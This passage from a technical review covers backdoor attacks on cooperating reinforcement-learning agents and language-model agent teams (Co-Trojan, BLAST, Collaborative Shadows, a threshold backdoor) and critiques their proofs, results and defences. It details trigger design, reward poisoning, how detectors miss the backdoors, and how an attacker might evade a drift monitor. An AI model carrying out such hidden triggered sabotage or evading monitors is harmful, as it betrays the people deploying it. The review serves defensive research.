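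Co-Trojan divides the directions in E⊥ into N groups and gives one group to each attacker. Attacker i uses a partial trigger fᵢ that lies only in its own group, and the whole trigger is the average of the parts:

$$f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

If there are two attackers and three directions, and the first direction is safe, the parts might be (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The whole trigger is then (0, 2, 2), which contains each part at half strength.

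### Training a malicious policy

For the training itself, Gao and colleagues use the three kinds of poisoning from *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an attack on a single agent. With π* as a normally trained policy, the attacker looks for a policy π̃ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\; R_{\text{clean}}(\pi^*)-R_{\text{triggered}}(\tilde\pi)\quad\text{while}\quad \big|R_{\text{clean}}(\pi^*)-R_{\text{clean}}(\tilde\pi)\big|<\epsilon$$

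R is the expected total reward, with or without the trigger. The attacker wants the policy to do as badly as possible when the trigger is present and about as well as a clean one otherwise.

In the "strong targeted" attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a few training states and overrides the agent's action. Half the time the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the reward to +1, and otherwise substitutes a different action and sets the reward to −1. Without the −1 rewards, the agent would learn that triggered states are good whatever it does. The "weak targeted" attacker can change states and rewards but not actions. In the untargeted attack, the attacker rewards random actions, so the agent learns to behave erratically when it observes the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues found that a targeted attack could succeed with 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million (0.025%).

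### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem states that, for any backdoor policy the attackers want, they can divide the trigger so that the merged policy accurately approximates it. It rests on three assumptions:

- Ordinary states stay within a fixed distance of zero in the E⊥ directions, and extreme states are rare.
- The trigger lies in E⊥, and the observations that contain it have an average length of at most B.
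- The policy is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving an observation by a distance r changes the action probabilities by at most L × r in total.

The proof then arrives at this inequality:

$$\Big\lVert \pi(s+f)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s+f_i)\Big\rVert\le 2LB$$

The first term is the policy's response to the whole trigger, and the second is its average response to the parts. Two observations of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so by the third assumption the policy's responses to them differ by at most 2LB. Averaging over the parts can't increase the difference.

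This bound is too loose to support the claim, and it doesn't shrink with more training or more attackers. Two sets of action probabilities can't differ by more than 2 in total, so a bound of 2 or more restricts nothing. A trigger that reliably switches the agent from one action to another changes the probabilities by exactly 2. If ordinary observations also have a length of at most B, such a switch is possible under the Lipschitz assumption only when 2LB is at least 2. So for any backdoor that works reliably, the inequality would hold even if the merged policy ignored the trigger.

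The inequality also holds for any clean L-Lipschitz policy, so it can't establish that a backdoor exists. The proof assumes that all contributed policies converge to the same π, although each attacker is meant to hide something different. It also gives each copy of the policy only its own part of the trigger, whereas a deployed agent would observe all the parts at once. The theorem doesn't cover dilution by honest agents, because every policy in the average carries part of the backdoor.

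The theorem also does not bound the loss of reward. Gao and colleagues claim in an appendix that averaging policies is equivalent to averaging the rewards they earn, but this is not true in general. Suppose an agent moves twice and earns 1 point if it goes the same way both times, and nothing otherwise. A policy that always goes left and a policy that always goes right each earn 1. The average of the two policies picks a side at random each time, so its expected reward is 0.5.

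### Results in two games

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the backdoor makes the paddle miss the ball. In Seaquest, it makes the player's submarine dive uncontrollably. They report that the trigger greatly lowered scores in both games under all three kinds of poisoning. They also report that scores were similar to TrojDRL's, both with and without the trigger.

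The paper reports these results only as smoothed curves of the score during training. It doesn't state how many attackers or honest agents took part in the Atari experiments, so readers can't tell at what level of dilution the attack still worked. It also describes the Breakout trigger as a sequence of actions, whereas the theorem assumes a perturbation of observations.

TrojDRL is a weak baseline because it plants a backdoor directly in one agent. A better test would have included one case where a single attacker shares a complete backdoor with the same group of agents, and another where every attacker shares the complete backdoor. Without these cases, we can't separate the benefit of dividing the backdoor from the benefit of having more attackers.

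*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared the effect of adding attackers with the effect of dividing the trigger among them in federated image classifiers. The trigger consisted of four short bars, and one, four or 14 of the 100 clients were malicious. Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised attack success in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, with the largest gain when the number of attackers rose from one to 14. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the full and divided triggers had the same amount of tuning. Dividing it helped most when the bars were in the four corners of the image, and did not help on colour photographs when the bars were close together.

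### Whether the parts are harder to detect

Gao and colleagues did not run a detector on either the partial or the complete policies. They reason that a policy with only part of a backdoor is less destructive and therefore less likely to attract attention. This is plausible in the maze, where the single attacker's policy visibly avoids the best route. But under their formal definition, a complete backdoor policy behaves exactly like an optimal one in ordinary states, so dividing the backdoor would not help it evade a detector that only checks behavior in those states.

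Averaging also limits how harmless the contributed policies can be, because an average can't exceed its largest member. If the merged policy takes the harmful action 90% of the time when the full trigger is present, at least one contributed policy must do so at least 90% of the time on the same input. Further training could change the merged policy, but an honest agent's own training doesn't reward strengthening the backdoor. A defender who knew the trigger could find the harmful policy by testing each contribution separately, but in practice defenders don't know the trigger, so the contributed policies might still escape notice.

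The image experiments provide little evidence that dividing an attack hides it from a server that filters updates. The table shows Lian and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with four attackers and the bars close together. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several submissions, FLAME groups similar updates and adds noise, and FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

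| Defence | Attack success, full trigger | Attack success, divided trigger | Malicious updates accepted, full trigger | Malicious updates accepted, divided trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

All three filters accepted slightly fewer updates from the attackers with a divided trigger. Spreading poison much more widely may still get past such filters. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), a study of language models, found that Krum and another filter kept attack success near zero when most clients were clean, but failed when poisoned samples were scattered thinly across many clients.

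### When one part is missing

Co-Trojan does not test what happens if one attacker drops out or an honest agent rejects one of the policies. In the two-lane example, the attack fails if either happens. By contrast, Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the four bars on the image classifiers and found that no model needed all of them. In models trained on a divided trigger, the best single bar achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. Training on parts had produced several triggers that each worked fairly well alone.

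If policies behave like image classifiers trained by averaging parameters, Co-Trojan would still work after losing an attacker. But each partial policy would then contain a working backdoor, which weakens the argument that the parts are harmless. Results from those classifiers may not carry over to game-playing agents that average action probabilities, so Co-Trojan needs to be tested directly with an attacker missing.

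### Defences against the merged policy

Gao and colleagues leave defences to future work, but the paper that supplied their definition of a trigger also contains one. Bharti and colleagues let the agent play in an environment known to be free of triggers, estimate the safe subspace from the states it visits, and afterwards remove everything outside that subspace from each observation before the policy receives it. A trigger in E⊥ disappears completely:

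$$\text{Proj}_E(s+f)=\text{Proj}_E(s)$$

This is true of the whole trigger and of every part, however many attackers there are. An honest agent could apply the filter to its merged policy without knowing who contributed what. The cost is that ordinary observations lose some detail too. If the policy plays optimally without the trigger, the filtered policy's shortfall in total reward is at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

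where d is the number of safe directions out of D, λᵢ is the variance of ordinary states in direction i, and ε is an estimation error that shrinks as the agent collects more clean states. In the boxing game, the number that the attacker changes is always zero in normal play, so removing it costs nothing. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that control mobile networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states.

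So Co-Trojan's assumptions make it vulnerable to an existing filtering defence. An attacker could avoid the filter by using a trigger that also varies in ordinary play, such as a sequence of normal moves, but the theorem doesn't cover such triggers.

Another option is to avoid merging all the agents' policies. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides agents into groups, trains one policy per group, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. In its example with three groups, two clean policies vote to go up and override a poisoned one that votes to go down. If Co-Trojan's parts only work together, placing the attackers in different groups would keep any policy from acquiring the whole backdoor. But if each part works alone, attackers in two of the three groups could outvote the one clean policy.

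A defender can also monitor the merged agent's actions while it runs, as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) does. *BehaviorGuard* surveys three backdoor attacks on cooperating teams but does not cover Co-Trojan. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* describes three backdoor attacks in its appendix and also omits Co-Trojan.

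## One backdoored agent in a cooperating team

BLAST, the attack by Fang and colleagues, plants the whole backdoor in one member of a team, whereas Co-Trojan divides it among several attackers. BLAST trains that member to mislead teammates whose policies are clean. In StarCraft battles, teams that normally won at least 95% of the time won between 0 and 18% of the time once the trigger had appeared. Some of this drop may come from the team fighting with one unit fewer, and the experiments don't separate that from the effect of misleading the teammates.

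### Earlier attacks on teams

In MARNet (2022), Chen, Zheng and Gong planted a backdoor in every agent. They used a pretrained expert model to identify bad actions and altered the team's reward so that the agents learned to take them. Any agent that observes the trigger then misbehaves immediately. The attack works, but it requires tampering with the whole team.

One4All (Zheng, Li and others, 2023) poisons only one agent, by altering its observations or rewards. The trigger is a distance condition that makes the agent take a fixed harmful action. Fang and colleagues object that this attack doesn't account for how the teammates respond. Agents trained to cooperate adapt to each other, so a competent team may compensate for one member's bad move.

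Many attacks on learned agents require the attacker to edit what the victim observes, even after deployment. Wang et al. (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, removed this requirement in two-player games by using the opponent's actions as the trigger. The attack lowered the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, applied the idea to teams, where one compromised agent's unusual actions activate backdoors in its teammates.

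Each agent in the team observes only its surroundings, so a trigger action has no effect if teammates can't see it. Repeating the action constantly would work better but would also attract attention. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate trigger policy to decide when to perform it.

To train it, they needed a number for how much a trigger action changes what the teammates observe. They used two small neural networks that each turn an observation into a list of numbers. One network, Ē, has random parameters that never change. The other, E, learns to reproduce Ē's output, but only on observations from ordinary games. On familiar observations the two outputs therefore agree, and on unfamiliar ones they usually don't. The distance between them measures how unusual an observation o is:

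$$r_{\text{obs}}(o)=\lVert E(o)-\bar E(o)\rVert_2$$

The trigger policy's reward at each step is the average of this score over the teammates' next observations, minus a fixed penalty α if the agent performed a trigger action. The policy therefore learns to wait until teammates can see the agent before performing one. Suppose α is 0.4. If the agent performs a trigger action in view of two teammates and their scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it does so out of sight and both scores are 0.1, the reward is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

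After the first trigger action in a game, the attacker reverses the sign of all later team rewards, so the agents learn to lose. This works only if the teammates can tell whether the trigger has occurred. If the trigger action doesn't change their observations, training rewards an action in one game and punishes it in another, even though the teammates observe the same thing in both. Chen and colleagues blame this conflict for the unstable results of an older method that performed the trigger at random moments. Their own attack also became unstable when they replaced the scores from the two networks with random numbers.

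They tested it in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each learned agent controls one unit and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The results, given as training curves, show high win rates in ordinary games and frequent losses in triggered ones. The attack was weaker, and no better than an adapted version of BACKDOORL, when the compromised agent controlled a marine in a mixed team of seven marines, two marauders and a medical transport. One marine among seven has little effect on what the other agents observe.

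The compromised agent also needs an outside signal, such as a timer, to stop cooperating. Otherwise the team would fail from the start and nobody would deploy it. Chen and colleagues train the teammates on the reversed rewards too, so harmful behaviour ends up in every policy. Fang and colleagues therefore understate what the attacker has to do when they describe this attack as targeting a single agent. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), a journal version, adds a study of defences.

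### A trigger made of enemy movements

BLAST extends the attack in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024). In both versions, the attacker plays on the opposing side after deployment and activates the backdoor by moving one enemy unit in a set pattern near the backdoored agent. Two of the researchers had already used movement patterns as triggers for driving policies.

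On the 8m map, where eight marines fight eight others, the trigger takes five time steps. The enemy unit starts 8.8 to 9.0 distance units east of the backdoored agent, moves west until it is 6.1 to 6.3 units away, returns to its starting distance, and repeats both moves. It stays within 0.1 units of the agent's north–south position throughout. BLAST uses the same pattern with rescaled coordinates.

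The agent must remember earlier steps to recognize the pattern, and no single position in it looks odd. Because the positions are relative to the agent, the attacker has to account for the agent's movement.

An enemy could perform the pattern by accident, but the narrow distance ranges make this unlikely. Neither study measures how often this happens. Harmful accidental activations would lower the backdoored team's win rate in games without a deliberate trigger, but that rate stayed close to the clean team's on most maps.

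In BLAST, the harmful behaviour begins only after the pattern is complete and lasts for a fixed period of 20 or 40 steps. In MARNet and One4All, the agent misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. Fang and colleagues expected BLAST's delay to make detection harder.

### Retraining one agent while the others stay fixed

The attacker starts with a team that already plays well and retrains one agent. The teammates take part in the training games, but their parameters stay frozen. The attacker could be a legitimate participant who contributes one agent to the team, or a contractor the owner hired to train the models.

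The attacker poisons each training game with probability p. In a poisoned game, the attacker looks for an enemy unit in the right starting position, controls it for the length of the trigger, and then returns control to the game's script. During the attack period that follows, the attacker replaces the backdoored agent's reward. At all other times, the agent receives the ordinary team reward.

The attacker stores poisoned and clean games separately and draws each training batch from the poisoned store with the same probability p, so at a poisoning rate of 5%, about 19 batches in 20 reinforce normal play. Fang and colleagues used 5% on 8m and on 3m, a map with three marines per side, and 2% on 2s3z, where each side has two stalkers and three zealots. When they tried rates from 2% to 20%, higher rates made the attack more successful but reduced ordinary performance more.

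### Rewarding the agent for what its teammates do

The replacement reward has to teach the agent to make the team lose. Yu and colleagues began by reversing the team reward R within its normal range:

$$r^{\text{rev}}_t=R_{\max}+R_{\min}-R_t$$

If rewards run from 0 to 20, a step that earned 15 now counts as 5. Unlike a change of sign, this keeps rewards in their usual range, which limits the damage to normal play. But an agent trained this way might only learn to play badly while its teammates still win.

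Both studies therefore added a reward for changing what the teammates do, and BLAST also replaced the reversed reward with one that depends on what the teammates observe. The attacker can't change the frozen policies directly. However, the backdoored agent's move affects the teammates' next observations, and those observations determine their next actions. Call the backdoored agent k, and write its harmful action as â. Teammate i's next observation is then

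$$\hat o_{i,t+1}=F(o_{i,t},\,\hat a_{k,t},\,a_{-k,t})$$

where F stands for the rules of the game and a₋ₖ for the teammates' actions.

The part of the reward based on observations steers each teammate towards a recorded moment of failure. The attacker first lets the clean team play many steps, sorts them by team reward, and takes each agent's observation after the step with the lowest reward. If that target is written as o^fail, bringing the teammates closer to it means minimising the total distance between their next observations and their targets. Reinforcement learning maximises its reward, so the attacker puts a minus sign in front of the distance:

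$$r^{\text{FS}}_t=-\sum_{i\neq k}\lVert \hat o_{i,t+1}-o_i^{\text{fail}}\rVert_2$$

Suppose the backdoored agent has two teammates. If it keeps fighting, their observations are 5 and 3 away from the targets, so the reward is −8. If it retreats and one teammate follows, the distances are 2 and 3 and the reward is −5, so the agent learns to prefer retreat.

This method of choosing the targets is weak because the lowest reward doesn't reliably identify a disaster. Fang and colleagues describe a StarCraft reward in which a lost battle earns 0, and a team earns more only by hurting or killing enemies or by winning. A team still walking towards the enemy would therefore also earn 0. The paper doesn't explain how to choose among the steps that earn 0.

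The part based on actions counts how many teammates act differently because of the backdoored agent's move:

$$r^{\text{AD}}_t=\sum_{i\neq k} d\big(\pi^c(\hat o_{i,t+1}),\;\pi^c(o_{i,t+1})\big)$$

Here πᶜ is the teammates' clean policy, and d is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they differ. The observation without a hat is what teammate i would have received if agent k had acted normally. No single game contains both observations, because agent k makes only one move at a time. Comparing a teammate's action with its previous one wouldn't help either, since actions change constantly in a battle.

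The attacker therefore plays the same step twice:

1. Save the state of the simulator and the agents' memories.
2. Let agent k take the action its clean policy would choose, let the teammates act, and record what each teammate would do next.
3. Restore the saved state, including the memories.
4. Let agent k take the action chosen by the policy in training, while the teammates repeat their earlier actions.
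5. Record what each teammate would do next this time, and count the differences.

Repeating the teammates' actions ensures that only agent k's choice differs between the two runs. Restoring their memories also keeps the first run from affecting the second. If one of two teammates attacks after the normal move but retreats after the harmful one, and the other attacks after both, the reward is 1.

This method measures influence in one direction only, from the backdoored agent to the others. Fang and colleagues take the idea from *Attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by adversarial minority influence*, by Li, Guo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had considered replaying steps in their own attack but rejected it, arguing that it makes simulation much more complex, is infeasible in a real environment, and misses effects that appear several steps later. The attacker in BLAST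 avoids the second problem by training in a simulator, which must be able to save and restore its state.

Fang and colleagues scale both parts to the range of the ordinary reward and combine them with a weight λ:

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,r^{\text{FS}}_t+\lambda\,r^{\text{AD}}_t$$

The 2024 attack uses the same formula with the reversed reward in place of the failure term. Both studies varied λ on 8m with teams trained by VDN, and the 2024 study also used teams trained by QMIX. The table shows the attack success rate, defined here as the relative fall in the team's win rate.

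| λ | 2024 attack, VDN | 2024 attack, QMIX | BLAST, VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward for changed actions) | 79.1% | 69.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 82.4% | not tested |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 70.0% | not tested |
| 1 (only changed actions) | 13.2% | 11.2% | 16.4% |

Rewarding the backdoored agent only for changing its teammates' actions does little damage. This makes sense because a teammate who shoots at a different enemy counts as much as one who runs away. It also fits the objection by Chen and colleagues that looking one step ahead misses later effects. But when mixed with other rewards, the same reward adds 12 to 22 percentage points, so influencing the teammates does seem to make the attack more effective.

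### How far the win rate falls

Fang and colleagues report four measures. Each is the difference between the backdoored team's result and the clean team's, divided by the clean team's result.

| Measure | Result compared | Trigger present for the backdoored team? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack effectiveness rate (AER) | Average reward per game | Yes |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Win rate | Yes |
| Clean performance variance rate (CPVR) | Average reward per game | No |
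| Winning rate variance rate (WRVR) | Win rate | No |

The attacker wants high values for AER and ASR and low values for CPVR and WRVR. On 8m with VDN, the clean team won 95.6% of its games, and the backdoored team won 3.1% after the trigger. This gives

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{|3.1-95.6|}{95.6}=\frac{92.5}{95.6}\approx 0.968$$

The paper reports 96.7%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. This ASR is not the share of games in which the attack worked. The clean team in this comparison also never faced the trigger movements.

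Without the trigger, the backdoored team won 93.7% of its games, so its WRVR is (95.6 − 93.7) ÷ 95.6, or 2.0%. AER was only 48.6% in the same experiment, because a losing team still earns rewards for damaging the enemy.

The next table gives the StarCraft results. MAPPO, the third algorithm, trains a separate policy for each agent and a central network that evaluates the team's situation.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins, no trigger | Backdoored team wins, trigger | ASR | WRVR |
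|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 3.4% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% | 6.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% | 3.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% | 4.6% (should be 1.6%) |
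| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 3.2% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% | 7.3% |

For VDN on 2s3z, the paper reports a WRVR of 4.6%, but its win rates of 95.1% and 93.6% give 1.5 ÷ 95.1, or 1.6%. Either the WRVR or one of the win rates is wrong. The 4.6% is probably a misprint of 1.6%. If so, the error makes the attack look easier to notice than it was.

MAPPO teams resisted the attack better, but the backdoor hurt their ordinary play more. On 2s3z, the backdoored MAPPO team did 7.1 percentage points worse than the clean team even without a trigger. An owner who knew the clean team's record could notice that drop after enough games. The table doesn't show the spread across training runs, so differences of a point or two between algorithms may be due to chance.

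BLAST improved on the 2024 attack, which reached 91.6% with VDN and 90.7% with QMIX on 8m. The two papers' figures for ordinary performance are harder to compare because the papers define CPVR differently. Yu and colleagues calculated it from win rates and reported 3.7% for VDN, while BLAST's 1.6% is based on rewards. The comparable BLAST figure is its WRVR of 2.0%, so the improvement is 1.7 percentage points rather than 2.1.

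### Misled teammates or a missing fighter

Recordings of individual games give some idea of how the team loses. After the trigger, the backdoored unit leaves the main fight but stays within sight of its teammates. Some of them follow it into bad positions, or stop shooting and start moving. The team also stops concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, as it does in ordinary games, and the backdoored unit is the last to die.

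Fang and colleagues call this a leverage effect, since one agent defeats the whole team. But an agent that walks away also leaves its side outnumbered. On 3m, the two remaining marines would have to fight three, and they might lose even if they played perfectly. On 8m, losing one marine in eight matters less, so the fall to 3.1% is better evidence that the teammates were misled.

Neither study runs the direct test, which would replace the backdoored agent with one that simply stops fighting when the trigger appears and compare the win rates. The experiments with λ come closest, because they show that an agent rewarded for changing its teammates' actions does more damage than one trained only on reversed rewards. But even the agent trained only on reversed rewards cut the VDN team's win rate by 79.1%, so much of the damage doesn't require a reward for influencing others.

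In the second setting, Pursuit, eight agents chase ten evaders across a grid. The agents earn 5 each when they surround an evader, with a small penalty for every step. The trigger is an evader that moves west, south, east and north, tracing a square near the backdoored agent. Fang and colleagues used a 5% poisoning rate and an attack period of 40 steps.

The Pursuit results appear only as curves, for VDN and QMIX. In this game, the attack delays the team but doesn't defeat it. As training progressed, the average reward in triggered games fell, while the reward in ordinary games returned to about its original level. In one pair of games with the same random seed, all the clean agents earned less during the attack period than they did without the attack. Most of them didn't recover quickly afterwards, apparently because the backdoored agent had drawn them away from the remaining evaders.

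### Detectors that miss the backdoor

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against two detectors designed for classifiers and one designed for reinforcement learning. For the classifier detectors, they collected 28,000 clean and 950 poisoned samples from VDN agents on 8m and grouped them by the action the agent took.

Activation clustering examines the activity in a network's second-to-last layer. In a poisoned classifier, images that belong to a class and images that the trigger has pushed into it often produce different patterns, so splitting the samples into two clusters can separate them. With BLAST, the clusters didn't match the clean and poisoned samples. Spectral signatures, a related method, scores each sample by how far it lies from the rest along the direction in which the samples vary most. The scores of BLAST's poisoned samples had roughly the same distribution as those of the clean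 samples.

The clustering may have failed partly because only about 3% of the samples were poisoned. An algorithm that has to divide battle data into two groups may well split it by a more common difference, such as whether enemies are in view.

BIRD, the detector for reinforcement learning, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a change to the agent's observations that makes the reward collapse. It then compares this collapse with the largest drops in reward during normal play. Of the nine backdoored models, one for each combination of map and algorithm, BIRD detected two: VDN on 3m and MAPPO on 2s3z.

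Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the delay between the trigger and the harmful actions. This is plausible for BIRD, which looks for a fall in reward while its reconstructed trigger is present. But the delay was the same for all three algorithms on each map, so it doesn't explain why BIRD detected two of the models. Fang and colleagues also didn't test BLAST without the delay. BIRD may instead have failed because it searches for a change to observations rather than a sequence of movements.

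### Monitoring what the agents do

*BehaviorGuard*, published in May 2026 and with three of the same authors as BLAST, doesn't look for the trigger at all. It monitors the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible actions and compares them with the same agent's behaviour in clean games. If action k normally has a mean probability of μₖ with a standard deviation of σₖ, the drift score at step t is

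$$\text{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid division by zero. Suppose an agent's probabilities for three actions are normally 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it now outputs 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the score is ½(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. If it outputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is ½(9 + 4 + 1) = 7.

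A step counts as suspicious if its score exceeds 95% of the scores from clean play. A single suspicious step may occur by chance, so the system waits for five in a row before intervening. It then has a 50% chance of replacing each action with the one most common at that point in clean games. In a cooperating team, it combines the evidence from all the agents and corrects all of them, because one agent's misbehaviour can disrupt the others.

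The main test on cooperating teams used MARNet, with a visual texture as the trigger. COMA is another algorithm that trains a central network to evaluate the team. Like BIRD, SHINE is a defence that reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. The table shows win rates.

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
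| Retraining | 98.6% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 93.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored most of the lost performance for both teams and barely affected ordinary games. SHINE did slightly better than BehaviorGuard with QMIX and worse with COMA. In the three two-player games attacked with BACKDOORL, BehaviorGuard raised the victim's win rate from 15.9–18.8% to 36.6–49.7%, close to or above its win rate without a trigger.

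BehaviorGuard also worked on single agents playing Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors. In Breakout, the trigger cut the average score from 445.3 to 33.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 517.8. The same test included the projection filter by Bharti and colleagues, which could in principle remove Co-Trojan's triggers. The filter cut the score in ordinary Breakout games from 445.3 to 212.2, so it can hurt normal play much more than the boxing example suggests.

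BehaviorGuard is relatively fast because it doesn't retrain the policy. In the Atari tests, preparation and 1,000 games took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

The evidence on BLAST itself is weaker. *BehaviorGuard* tested defences against an attack described as similar to BLAST, which targets cooperating teams and is triggered by sequences of agents' actions. It reports that the BehaviorGuard defence recovered 0.953 of the lost performance, SHINE 0.840 and BIRD 0.817. It gives no win rates for this attack.

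BIRD's score is surprising, given that BIRD missed seven of the nine BLAST models. The new attack may be easier to counter than BLAST, or BIRD's retraining may weaken a backdoor even when its detection step misses it. BehaviorGuard has not been tested on the original BLAST models, so its score of 0.953 doesn't show how well it would work against them.

The five-step wait could also matter more against BLAST, whose attack period on 8m lasts only 20 steps. A quarter of that period would pass before BehaviorGuard intervened, even if every harmful step looked suspicious. Some harmful steps may not, because moving away from a fight is a normal action in StarCraft.

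The defender also needs reliable records of clean play, which someone who has only downloaded a finished policy may not have. *BehaviorGuard* acknowledges that new opponents or an updated policy could require new records. It leaves to future work the problem of attackers who deliberately minimise drift. A BLAST attacker already designs the backdoored agent's reward, so they could try to evade the monitor by adding a penalty for unusual action probabilities.

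## Backdoors in teams of language-model agents

Language models can also work in teams. One agent may divide a user's request among several others that query databases or call online services, or a group may discuss a question for a few rounds and vote on the answer. The agents exchange ordinary text, and each acts on what the others have written. Two recent attacks exploit this. In Collaborative Shadows, from October 2025, the attacker hides pieces of a harmful program in several agents' tools without changing the models. In a collective evidence-threshold backdoor, from August 2026, the attacker trains a model so that its copies misbehave once enough of them take part in the same conversation. Testing one agent alone would miss the harmful behaviour in either attack, but both leave traces that a defender can find.

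### A program scattered across tools

A tool is software that a language model can call, such as a database query or a weather service. In Collaborative Shadows, a manager agent divides a task among several sub-agents. Some of their tools return the genuine result followed by an encrypted fragment of a program. The sub-agent can't read the fragment and keeps working, but the fragment stays in its memory. After the agents have finished, a component outside the team collects the fragments, decrypts them, and runs the program if it is complete.

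The attack doesn't train or alter a model, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense of a learned link between a trigger and a behaviour. The closest thing to a trigger is the agents calling the right tools during one task. In the original experiments, the attacker also worded the user's request so that the agents would call those tools. With an ordinary request, the poisoned tools almost never led to a successful attack.

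Testing a single agent produces a correct result, sensible reasoning and a string of unreadable characters. Even a test of the whole team looks normal until it ends, because the program runs only afterwards. Co-Trojan also divides an attack among agents, but each of its partial policies may work alone, whereas a single encrypted fragment does nothing.

In the original experiments, the attack's success rate was above 98% on database tasks and above 95% on tasks that combine several roles, and ordinary accuracy changed little. On a harder set of database tasks, the success rate ranged from 51% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77% with Qwen3-30B. Accuracy on these harder tasks fell by 11 percentage points with Gemini and rose by 8 with GLM-4.5-Air, so the claim that the attack leaves ordinary performance intact is less well supported there.

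Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, rebuilt the attack with five openly available models, and it succeeded much less often. The table shows how often the program executed, counting only runs in which a tool delivered at least one fragment.

| Model | Overall | Database tools | Online-service tools |
|---|---|---|---|
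| All models | 43.6% | 36.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.1% | 80.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 62.3% | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.5% | 19.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.1% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5% | 7.0% | 22.0% |

The program needed four fragments from four different tool calls, so one skipped call would stop it. If a team had an independent 80% chance of making each call, all four fragments would arrive in only 41% of runs. This probably explains part of the gap, since several of the models are small. The new version also ran the sub-agents at the same time rather than one after another.

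The attacker in this version controls some of the tools, the component that assembles the program, and the wording of the task. An attacker with this much access could put the whole harmful program in that component, which runs after every task, so dividing the program mainly helps to hide it from anyone who inspects the component.

### A backdoor with a threshold

Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, put the attack in the model's weights instead. The attacker fine-tunes a model, and some agents in the team run this poisoned version while the rest run a clean one. The poisoned model learns to begin its replies with one of a few harmless-sounding phrases, which serve as cues. It also learns to respond to the number of peers whose latest message contains a cue. For agent i in round t, this number is

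$$k_{i,t}=\sum_{j\in N_i(t)} e(m_{j,t})$$

where N is the set of peers whose messages the agent can see, and e is 1 if peer j's latest message m contains a cue and 0 otherwise. If k is below a threshold T, the agent answers normally. If k reaches T, it gives the attacker's answer. No extra software does this counting after deployment, so the model has to learn the rule in training.

Suppose T is 3 and all agents can see each other's messages. Three poisoned agents each see two cues and answer normally. If a fourth is added, each sees three cues, and all four switch to the attacker's answer. A tester who runs up to three copies of the model together therefore sees only normal answers. The poisoned agents supply the trigger themselves, whereas in BLAST the attacker had to move an enemy unit to activate the backdoor.

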